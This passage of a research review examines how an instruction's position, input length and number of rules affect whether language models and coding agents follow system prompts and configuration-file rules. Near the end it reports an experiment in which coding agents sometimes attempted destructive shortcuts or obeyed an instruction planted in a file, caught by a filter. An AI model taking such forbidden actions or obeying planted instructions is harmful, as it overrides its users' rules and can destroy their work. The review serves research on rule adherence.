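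Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, found the same in eight search models, which rank documents instead of writing answers. Training on questions about the beginning, middle or end of documents made each model favour that part. Balanced training reduced the gap between the best and worst positions, as a share of the best, by 56% to 87%. Even the models without a causal mask learned to favour the part their training emphasised.

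Wu and colleagues' own small networks also support this, because they showed a U-shape only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. All these experiments test how well models find information, but the reasoning should extend to instructions. If the rules that matter during an assistant's training are usually in the system prompt, training should teach the model to give that position extra weight.

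### A 500-token policy among 200,000 tokens

The other argument, that a long input strips a safety prompt of nearly all its influence, wrongly assumes that attention is divided equally among tokens. On that assumption, a company's 500-token safety policy would get 0.25% of the attention in a 200,000-token input. That share would be correct for one layer of an untrained network, where all scores are about equal, but training serves largely to make the scores unequal.

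Suppose each policy token scores d points higher than each of the other 199,500 tokens. The policy's share of attention is then

500eᵈ / (500eᵈ + 199,500).

The policy gets 0.25% of the attention when d = 0, but about 50% when d = 6. Length still matters, because the same six-point lead would give the policy 91% of the attention in a 20,000-token input. If scores can't rise above some limit, adding enough text will eventually push any policy's share close to zero. How soon that happens depends on the scores, which can't be worked out from the number of tokens alone.

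Attention weight is also an imperfect measure of influence. A token with a small value vector contributes little even when its weight is large. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured this in models that process images as well as text. In most of the model families with sinks among the image tokens, those sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% of the size of the full output. In Gemma-4, however, sinks supplied most of the output. Information can also travel indirectly, through other tokens. In the four-token example without residual connections, the last token gives token 1 only a quarter of its attention in each layer, but after two layers 52% of its content comes from token 1.

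Liu also measured how much attention went to the key sentence in 126,473 trials of the secret-code experiment. In five models, attention on that sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much extra text hurt the answer, while input length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the extra text did almost no harm until attention on the sentence fell to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short input. Below that, performance worsened quickly. Liu didn't alter the attention directly, so the results don't prove that losing it caused the errors.

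Dilution does occur in some systems. *LongGuard* (2026) studied six moderation models, which label text as safe or unsafe. As harmless text accumulated around an unsafe passage, attention on the passage fell. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the longer input, attention on it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone didn't cause the fall. Training can also change how much attention the content receives. In *FocuSFT* (2026), the content of a 4,096-token session received 41.4% of attention after a modified form of fine-tuning, compared with 13.5% after standard fine-tuning.

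Other papers assume dilution or infer it. In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) assume that the chance of a model acting on a written instruction never rises as the input grows, and eventually falls to zero. From this they derive that compliance with a set of written rules also falls to zero. Their experiment compared four ways of running one security audit, but didn't vary the input's length to test the assumption. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) suggests that competition for attention explains why a reasoning method worked in a 10-line prompt but not in a 60-line one, but it doesn't measure attention. *LaPA²* (2025) assumes equal average scores to predict that attention on a fixed opening passage falls in proportion to 1/length, and its measurements follow that trend well. Showing that a safety policy loses influence this way would also require measuring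 whether the model still follows it.

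## Facts and questions placed in the middle of long inputs

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that made the U-shaped curve well known, in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They put that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 others and asked the question at the end. A search system had picked the other paragraphs as the most relevant ones that didn't contain the answer, which made them convincing distractors.

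With 20 documents, accuracy (in percent) varied with the position of the useful one:

| Position | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B (16K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| Fifth | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Tenth | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| Fifteenth | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| Last | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model used in ChatGPT at the time, answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no documents. It did slightly worse when given 20 documents with the useful one in tenth place. Compared with that arrangement, its score was 22 points higher when the useful document came first and 9.4 points higher when it came last. Claude-1.3's score varied by about 4 points depending on the document's position, and LongChat-13B did no better with the document at the end than in the middle. With this many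 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so chance doesn't explain the differences between models.

Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested some simple explanations for the U-shape. It remained when they used random paragraphs as distractors, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. It also appeared in a model without instruction training. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, though, only those with 13 and 70 billion parameters showed the U-shape, while the one with 7 billion did better only when the relevant item was near the end of the list.

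A simpler task was to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16K window fell to 45.6% at its worst position. Its score rose to 100% when the identifier also appeared before the list. Adding the question before the documents did little to improve results on the document task.

### The same test on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test in October 2026 on eight newer models, with 500 questions per language and the same five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The other six models had gaps of 2.1 to 3.5 points.

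A two-point gap may be noise. The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 70% accuracy with 500 questions, that is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205,

or about two points for each of the five scores.

Asking the same questions at every position cancels some of this error, depending on how often moving the document changes the result. Suppose that between any two positions the result changes for one question in ten, as often for the better as for the worse. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points. Even with no position bias, the best of five scores would beat the worst by about 2.3 points on average. GPT-5.2's gap is smaller than that, while Qwen3-1.7B's is about three times as large and hard to attribute to chance.

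Most of the models still did slightly better with the document at the start or end than in the middle. This pattern across models is better evidence of a small remaining effect than the gap in any one model.

Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from easier distractors rather than better models. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, so most had nothing to do with the question. Every model tested in 2023 scored higher with random distractors than with convincing ones. Search tools return documents on the right subject, so repeating the test with convincing distractors would better reflect actual use.

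Position mattered slightly more in other languages than in English, where the average gap was 3.1 points. The gap was 4.0 points in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, two large models developed in China, had gaps of more than 6 points in Arabic, while GPT-5.2 had a gap of 1.2. Li and colleagues give no error bars, and without them a one-point difference between languages is too small to interpret.

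They also tested multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option from A through D. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, its accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese. Its gap in the Chinese document test was only 2.7 points, so a model that finds facts consistently wherever they appear can still be sensitive to the order of answer options.

Thinking models had flatter curves in the document test, though the evidence covers only the two DeepSeek models. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. In 38% of them, the version without thinking failed to sort out conflicting information, and in 28% it overlooked the most relevant document. They found no explanation for the rest.

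### Inputs that nearly fill the context window

The 20-document inputs of 2023 were only about 3,000 tokens long, and some later studies with inputs of around 100,000 tokens found no U-shape. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed that these results differ because the inputs filled different shares of the models' context windows. They tested six open models with windows of 8K to 128K tokens and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. They placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of unrelated text and had the models answer true-or-false questions about the passage.

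Veseli and colleagues measured the advantage at each end separately:

primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

The study counted a U-shape only if accuracy was higher at both the start and the end of the input than in the middle, and measured its strength as the sum of those two advantages. The U-shape was strongest when inputs took up no more than half the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up, leaving only an advantage for later text.

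The middle therefore didn't become easier to use when the U-shape disappeared. For example, a model that scores 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 90% at the end would have a strength of 40. If its score at the start dropped to 68%, the strength would fall to zero, although the middle would still be 20 points worse than the end.

System prompts stand at the start, so this result is more relevant to them than the original curve. If instructions behaved like these facts, a nearly full window would reduce compliance with the system prompt more than compliance with a rule typed halfway through the session. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128K tokens, gave similar results. The models tested generally favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

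The share of the window can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu, Lin and colleagues gave the same 20 documents to two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 4K and 16K windows. The input filled about 72% of the smaller window and 18% of the larger one. The two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position, and the fuller window did not reduce the advantage of placing information at the start.

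The length of the texts used in training may matter more than the official limit. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, an older Google encoder-decoder model. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when inputs stayed within the 2,048 tokens used in training, but longer inputs produced a U-shape. Veseli and colleagues suggest that training mostly on short texts could explain why they found the strongest U-shape in shorter inputs. Their largest window was 128K tokens, so it's uncertain whether the halfway point applies to a model with a million-token window.

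They also tested whether position affects reasoning itself or only the finding of facts. They paired each reasoning question with a question about a fact it depended on. When models got the fact right, they answered 72% to 82% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 35% to 52% when they got it wrong. Position also affected reasoning much less when the model got the fact right. Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore seems to come from failures to find the fact, although the evidence is correlational.

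### Tasks that change the curve

The weakest position also depends on what the model has to do. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the familiar pattern in three models given inputs of 4K to 16K tokens, with all three doing worst when the evidence was near the middle. One of them, Jev, is a decision model, which picks from a limited set of outputs instead of writing freely. Restricting the output evidently doesn't make the middle of the input easier to use.

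Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models on United Nations reports of 8K to 128K tokens in six languages and found that the effect of position depended on the task. Accuracy was lowest in the middle when the models answered questions about specific details or rewrote a missing paragraph, but highest in the middle when they chose a missing sentence from several options. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this peak to superficial clues, such as repeated names, which are more useful in the body of a report than in its opening and closing sentences. The models averaged only 21% on this task, so the peak doesn't show that they understood the middle well.

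In another experiment on the missing sentences, Li, Xu and colleagues moved the instructions, which makes it closer to the problem of safety prompts. The instructions and answer options normally came after the report. The researchers put them together in the middle of the report or just after its opening part. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instructions and fell for distant ones, so the distance between an instruction and the text it applies to mattered as well as the position of either in the input.

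In short inputs, models can even use the later text least. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to use the information to describe the topic. The answers drew most on the first quarter of the sentences and least on the last quarter. Shuffling the sentences barely changed this pattern, and the two reasoning models showed it too. But the researchers didn't ask for a particular fact, so the models could have produced the same pattern by covering the first points fully and then stopping, even if they were able to find the later ones.

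Favoring recent text can also reduce accuracy. *EXCISE* (2026) tested nine models on medical exam questions with one distracting sentence added at the start, middle or end of the patient's story. All nine were least accurate with the distraction at the end, by 4.1 to 10.5 points. A test that moves only useful text would miss this problem, which could affect agents that read web pages and emails because their most recent input will often be irrelevant.

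### Decline with total length

Accuracy can also fall as the input grows, wherever the key text is. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, for its report *Context Rot* (2025). The models became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes the stronger claim that length itself harms performance. In five models, performance on maths, question answering and code fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when the filler was blank space and when the researchers hid the filler from the model. However, hiding the filler may itself have caused some of the decline, because in Liu's secret-code experiment it harmed performance far more than leaving the filler visible.

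Tests on natural documents have a different problem, which is that longer inputs can come with harder questions. According to *General Decision Models*, Jev's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4K to 8K tokens to 74.5% for inputs of around 20K, but the longer inputs had different questions, which may have been harder.

Some newer models handle much longer inputs. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of linked items in inputs of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at all three lengths. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. That 11-point decline wasn't statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real one.

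Performance on long inputs also depends on how difficult the task is. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's score fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A good score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a harder one at the same length.

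### Moving the whole problem into the middle

Most of these tests kept the question at the end and moved only the evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the task itself, in a test they call Context Rot Evaluation. They placed a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, at the end or in the middle of inputs of 8K, 32K and 64K tokens. The filler was either other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, or neutral text from Wikipedia and the news. Each of nine models received 50 problems per condition.

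The table gives the middle drop at 64K, in percentage points. The last four models are newer releases from the same companies as the models above them. Zhang and colleagues did not test these four with neutral text.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
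| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not tested |

When the filler was worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems when they were at the end of the input and 8% when they were in the middle. Three of the four newer models changed by no more than 4 points. When the filler was unanswered problems, however, all four newer models did worse in the middle at every input length, by 16 to 56 points.

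Reasoning before answering didn't prevent this in three of the newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose curve in Li and colleagues' document test was nearly flat.

With samples of only 50, the 95% margin of error at 50% accuracy is about 14 points either way. Only 6 of the 27 drops with worked solutions were significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76% in the middle with one random sample of unanswered problems and 90% with another. Chance could account for some of the smaller drops, but not the 88-point one.

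Zhang and colleagues then left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 8K, this brought all nine models within 4 points of their usual score with the problem at the end. Of the four models they tested at 64K, two recovered almost completely and two remained 10 and 12 points short. They consider these results consistent with an effect of position. The copy does show that the models could solve the problems, but it also makes the target the last problem in the input, where the one to be solved would normally be.

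### Which problem is the model supposed to solve?

An input with many maths problems has to indicate which one the model should answer. Zhang and colleagues don't print their prompts or explain how they marked the target problem. If they didn't mark it, answering the last problem was reasonable, because the latest question in an ordinary chat is usually the one to answer.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. When the target was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when the target was at the end. With worked solutions at 8K, every wrong answer Qwen 2.5-7B gave when the target was in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem.

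Three of the newer models had almost no drop when the filler was maths problems with worked solutions, but a large drop when the filler problems were unanswered. This may be because a capable model can work out that it should solve the target when it is the only problem without a solution. When the filler problems have no solutions either, the target looks like all the others.

Putting the target in the middle twice, with no copy near the end, also helped. With unanswered problems at 8K, Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%. However, a problem that appears twice stands out from the rest.

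Filler questions similar to the target question lowered accuracy even when the target came last. Zhang and colleagues gave three models multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, with unanswered science questions as filler. With the target at the end, accuracy was 28 to 46 points lower than with no filler, a drop that placement in the middle can't explain.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that when a question was followed by unrelated chat history, models tended to answer only the last message. The researchers put the question last in their main experiments so that this tendency wouldn't distort the results.

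Ambiguity doesn't explain the results with neutral text, where there was only one problem to solve. Qwen 2.5-7B still did about 30 points worse in the middle at both 32K and 64K, averaged over two random samples. That looks like a real effect of position in a small, older model. When the filler was unanswered problems, wrong answers in the middle rarely matched the last filler problem, so those models weren't simply solving the last one. They may have started to solve all the problems in turn, since wrong answers that matched the filler were more common where models more often reached their output limit. Doubling the limit hardly changed the scores, but an 8K input has room for roughly a hundred short problems, so even the larger limit may have been too low to finish them.

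Neutral text gives the clearest measure of position alone. With it, MiMo-v2-Flash solved all 50 problems in the middle of a 64K input, so its 88-point fall with worked solutions came from the competing problems combined with the target's position among them. Of the four failures behind the deleted folder, this is closer to defeat by competing text than to weak use because of position. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions might describe their results better than sensitivity to position. A further test could help settle this by giving the target the same clear label at both positions and telling the model to solve only the labelled problem. If the drop disappears, it was caused by ambiguity about which problem to solve.

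### What benchmarks measure and what they should report

Even if ambiguity explains much of the drop, most benchmarks couldn't have detected it. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 11 long-context benchmarks. Needle-in-a-Haystack and RULER vary the target's position systematically, but they mainly test finding and tracking information. BABILong and LongReason test reasoning, but position is a side issue in both, and LongReason only compares placing the question before the background text with placing it after. InfiniteBench controls position in only some tasks. The remaining six, including LongBench and SCROLLS, do not control where the relevant information appears. None of the 11 varies position, filler and length together in reasoning tasks.

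Companies' own results don't fill the gap. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched the official documents of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 for results on seven families of long-context benchmarks. Of the 28 possible results, none appeared in a main results table and four appeared in secondary tables. The main tables did include 20 of the 28 possible results on seven coding and agent benchmarks.

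This audit covers only Chinese companies and a fixed list of benchmarks. A company could report long-context tests that aren't on the list, such as MRCR, which *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one.

An average over positions can hide a severe failure. In the two positions at 64K with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash averaged 52%, the same as a model that scored 52% everywhere. Liu, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023 that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs reliably should show a small difference between its best and worst positions. Zhang and colleagues ask for accuracy at each position, at least one position away from the ends, full details of the model's settings, and results that show no effect. The problems with their own test and the earlier ones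 suggest several additions:

- **The exact prompt**, including how it identifies the target and where the question or instruction stands.
- **A neutral-filler condition**, so that readers can separate position from competition with similar text.
- **The input's length** in tokens and as a share of the window.
- **A check that the target was still there.** Some tests shorten inputs to fit a limit. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* points out that cutting the middle can remove the answer itself, and the loss would then look like weak use of the middle.
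- **The number of questions**, whether they were the same at every position, and a margin of error.

Most of these studies use too few questions to detect small differences between positions, and a sample of 50 can reveal only large failures. At 70% accuracy and the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher would need about 8,200 questions per position for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-percentage-point difference. Using the same questions at both positions would reduce this to about 2,000 if the result changes for one question in ten.

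A benchmark used to draw conclusions about system prompts also needs a condition with the key text at the start. Context Rot Evaluation has no such condition, so it can't show a primacy effect. A test of rules would also need to vary the distance between the rule and the request that makes it relevant, much as Li, Xu and colleagues did with their instructions.

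## Rules in instruction lists and in coding agents' configuration files

A test with a hidden fact ends with a question that identifies what the model should look for. With a standing rule, the model has to apply the rule to everything it writes, without any such reminder at the end of the input. Coding agents are a good place to test this, because developers give them standing rules in plain-text configuration files. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and several other agents read AGENTS.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent adds the file's text to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout. Some of these rules concern safety. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey of 2,303 such files, of which 14.8% had security-related content.

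### One harmless rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test whether a configuration file's layout affects compliance with a rule in it. The rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. A script checked all 16,050 functions. In sessions without a configuration file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so any compliance came from the rule.

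Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project. McMillan ran 50 sessions with each version of the file, 10 on each of five programming tasks. To test position, McMillan put the rule on five different lines of a 250-line file in which nothing contradicted it.

| Line with the rule | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

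The last line had the lowest rate, so these rates don't form a U-shape. The planned test for any difference between the positions gave p = 0.83, meaning that if position had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in 83% of such experiments.

File length made no detectable difference either. With the rule near the top, compliance was 60.0% in a 25-line file, 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500. Compliance was also about the same whether a second file contained a contradictory instruction to keep such comments out of functions (64.1%) or not (63.7%).

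A result like this can mean that there is no effect or that there are too few data to see one. A Bayes factor helps tell these apart by comparing how probable the data are with and without an effect. For file length it was 0.096, so the data were about ten times as probable if length had no effect as under the alternative McMillan specified. For the contradiction it was 0.053, so the data were about 19 times as probable without an effect. McMillan has no such support for position, so the study is better evidence against an effect of file length than against an effect of position.

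McMillan's study can still exclude a large effect of position. In simulations, 50 sessions per version gave a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point shift in compliance at the most extreme position, and at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point shift. For file length, the chance of detecting a 10-point shift was only 70%.

McMillan also concludes that the study rules out position effects above about 6 points, which goes too far. Compliance was 5.9 points lower when a rule was on the last line than when it was near the top, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, so the true gap could be between about zero and nearly 12 points. The simulations make the upper end of that range unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a true loss of five points.

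A more basic limit is that the experiment varied the rule's position only within the file, not across the whole input. The file's 250 lines come to about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, all loaded when the session starts. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom shifted it by a few thousand tokens at most, and all five positions got farther from the end of the input as the session continued. The experiment didn't test a rule in the middle of a 200,000-token input, or one that a user types on turn thirty.

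### Compliance over the course of a session

The task affected compliance much more than the file's layout did. Compliance ranged from 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it built a button. Each additional function the agent wrote in a session also lowered the odds of compliance, by 5.6% on average.

Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance, so a 95% compliance rate means odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19. After fifteen further functions, the odds would be

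19 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 8.0,

which is a compliance rate of 8.0/9.0, or about 89%. The same fifteen steps would take a model that started at 65%, closer to the rates in this study, down to about 44%.

The decline was far from steady, and these averages combine three quite different tasks (the other two usually produced only one function). There was no detectable overall decline when the agent added a login system. The odds of compliance fell by 4.5% per function when it reorganised the sidebar, and by 16.9% when it built an analytics dashboard. At the dashboard's rate, fifteen functions would lower compliance from 95% to 54%.

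Omissions also started early. In sessions that had any, the median position of the first was the fourth function, and the agent still followed the rule in 55% of cases after that. The rule is unlikely to have been removed from the agent's input, because the agent would then have had no reason to resume following it. Compliance also varied by type of file. In the dashboard task, compliance in interface component files was 98% among the first three functions of a session and 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third, but it stayed high in files for whole pages and layouts. Sessions sometimes seemed to recover toward the end, largely because the agent was by then writing more page and layout files.

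McMillan noticed the decline while examining the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs replication. It could also have several causes. The input grows, functions without the comment accumulate in the code and the agent may copy their style, and the agent moves on to different kinds of function. The experiment didn't vary these separately.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) did plan such a test in advance, giving four coding agents a series of three-step tasks. The result was inconclusive. Automated checks raised somewhat more warnings about code from the third step than from the first, but the difference was within the margin of error. Dhuri also read the 31 warnings about the finished code and found that all were false alarms, so the checks were a poor measure of whether the agents followed the rules less closely in later steps.

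Some evidence from conversations suggests that compliance declines. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, in which compliance with even a single requirement fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. The cause is again unclear.

### The order of rules in a list

Other researchers have tested lists of requirements for a single answer, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or no commas. These lists are short, usually well under a thousand tokens, so the tests measure whether a rule's position among other rules matters.

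In an early study, *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) found that the order of rules affected how many of them models followed. They gave six models seven rules at a time and arranged the rules by difficulty, which they measured by how often models followed each type. Llama 3 8B followed 53.3% of the rules when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 5 percentage points from the same change.

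Later papers sometimes cite a much larger effect of 25 points from this study. That figure comes from a different set-up, in which the researchers gave the rules one at a time over several turns and scored only the final answer. Llama 3 8B then followed content rules, which were among the easiest, 17% of the time when they came early and 87% when they came late. It followed length rules, the hardest type, 44% of the time when they came early and 63% when they came late. The model apparently satisfied the latest request and broke earlier ones as it rewrote the answer. This strong recency effect comes from repeated rewriting, not from the order of rules within one prompt.

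Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, shuffled lists of up to ten rules and found no consistent relation between a rule's position and compliance in five open models. The models generally followed rules in the middle at least as often as those at either end.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) tested seven models on marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, with up to 20 rules each. They reported clear effects of rule order. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones.

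*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) found that a rule's position in a list had almost no effect on whether models followed it. Fifteen models each received up to 12 rules in random order, and a program checked whether they followed each one. Position explained less than 0.1% of the variance in compliance. The direction of the effect also changed with list length, slightly favouring later rules in lists of three and earlier rules in lists of five.

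### Why these studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies report their results. Whether a model follows a rule is a yes-or-no outcome that depends mostly on the rule and the model, so position can affect compliance while explaining very little of the variance. If overall compliance is about 50%, a 3-percentage-point difference between the first and second halves of a list explains only about 0.1% of the variance. Vasileva's result therefore rules out a large general effect but not a small one.

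Vasileva also combines all 15 models into one correlation for each list length. If some models favour early rules and others late ones, as Purpura and colleagues found, the two tendencies would partly cancel out. The direction can also change within a single model, so the type of rule may matter as much as the model. In an older experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models had to write a text that included a list of given words, and Llama 3 8B used the later words more often. In Zeng and colleagues' single prompts, the same model obeyed a rule about the output language 67% of the time when the rule came early and 28% when it came late.

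Zeng and colleagues sorted the rules by difficulty, so moving the hard rules to the front also moved the easy ones to the back. Their average therefore shows which arrangement works better, not whether early positions are better in general. Elder and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the rules, as did Vasileva.

Purpura and colleagues also shuffled the rules, but their compliance scores mix the effect of position with the effect of the number of rules. Their score for position p is the average over every list with at least p rules, so position 1 includes lists of every length, while position 20 includes only the longest lists, which are the hardest. Suppose a model follows 90% of the rules in lists of up to ten and 80% in longer ones, regardless of position. If every length is equally common, the score would be 85% for position 1 and 80% for position 15, which looks like a primacy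 effect. Some of the early advantage they found in Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek could come from this. The late advantage in the other models couldn't, because this calculation lowers the scores of late positions relative to early ones.

The mix of rules at each position may also have distorted the scores. Purpura and colleagues could balance it only approximately, and their rules varied widely in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 8B followed an instruction to organise the text into dashed lists 7% of the time but followed several others almost always, so a few extra hard rules at one position would noticeably lower the score there. Claude's and Gemini's scores peaked sharply at position 19 and dropped abruptly at position 20. A small, uneven sample could produce that pattern, whereas a general preference for late rules probably wouldn't.

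Longer lists may have stronger position effects. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which a model must include up to 500 given words in a business report. When the list was short, models missed words in the first and last thirds about equally often. At 150 to 200 words, they missed noticeably more in the last third, and with even more words the difference disappeared. Most experiments with 20 rules or fewer would not reveal such an effect.

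### The number of rules

Adding rules lowers compliance far more consistently than changing their order does. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls the decline robust and reports that several groups have replicated it. In Elder and colleagues' experiment, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the rules when given two and 66% when given ten. The weakest, Mixtral-8x7B, fell from 56% to 39%. By comparison, the largest gap between positions in McMillan's experiment was 5.9 points.

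Vasileva fitted a simple formula to the average for all 15 models. With k rules, the share that models follow is

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹,

so each additional rule reduces compliance with every rule to 92.2% of its previous level. With eight rules, the formula gives about 41%. The chance of satisfying all eight at once was only 5.7%. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, satisfied every rule less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models reached that point with three or fewer. These were demanding rules, such as avoiding a particular letter or making each sentence longer than the last, so a list of ordinary instructions should cause less trouble.

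Some of the decline may come from rules that make each other harder to follow. For example, it can be hard to write at least 300 words without repeating any, although neither rule forbids the other. Elder and colleagues measured this by giving a model two rules at a time and counting how often it broke at least one. They combined the counts into a conflict score, whose average rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten. The score rose because it adds up a rule's conflicts with all the others, and each rule in a list of ten has nine others instead of one. Divided by the number of other rules, the averages are 0.24 and 0.23, so the average pair conflicted no more in long lists. A single difficult rule also raises the score even if it conflicts with nothing. The scores do predict which lists of the same length are harder for models to follow, but they don't show how much of the decline comes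 from conflict.

Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, complied less as rules were added, even when the rules could not interfere with each other. The model received meaningless text and rules that each replaced one word with another. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its rate of correct replacements dropped below 95%, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing.

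Yet compliance was no lower with McMillan's 500-line file than with the 25-line one. The added lines resembled ordinary project documentation, and most probably had no bearing on how a function should begin, whereas every rule in the list experiments applied to the same answer. Compliance may fall with the number of rules a model has to satisfy at once, rather than the number of lines it has read. If so, deleting background information from a configuration file might help little, while deleting rules that apply to every function could help more. None of these studies tested this directly.

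### How far a marker comment can stand for a safety rule

The marker comment is useful for research because no model adds it without being told to. A real safety rule often repeats what the model already learned in training. Dhuri put coding agents in situations where they could, for example, use a destructive shortcut or obey an instruction planted in a file. A filter blocked and recorded any attempt to do so. Agents attempted a violation in 3 of 45 runs without a rules file and in 2 of 45 with one. Violations were too rare to show whether the file had any effect, let alone whether a rule's position in it mattered.

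But the comment asks for an action, while a safety rule such as "do not delete anything until I approve" forbids one, and this difference could affect the result. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that compliance with formatting rules fell by 2% to 21% when models had to do another task at the same time, and that it fell most for rules about the end of the answer. According to Kutomanov, compliance with prohibitions hardly fell in that experiment. Vasileva's results are similar. Models obeyed a ban on a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time on average across all list lengths. For a required number of paragraphs, the rates were 100% and 40%. Compliance with a prohibition might therefore decline less over a long session than compliance with the marker did.

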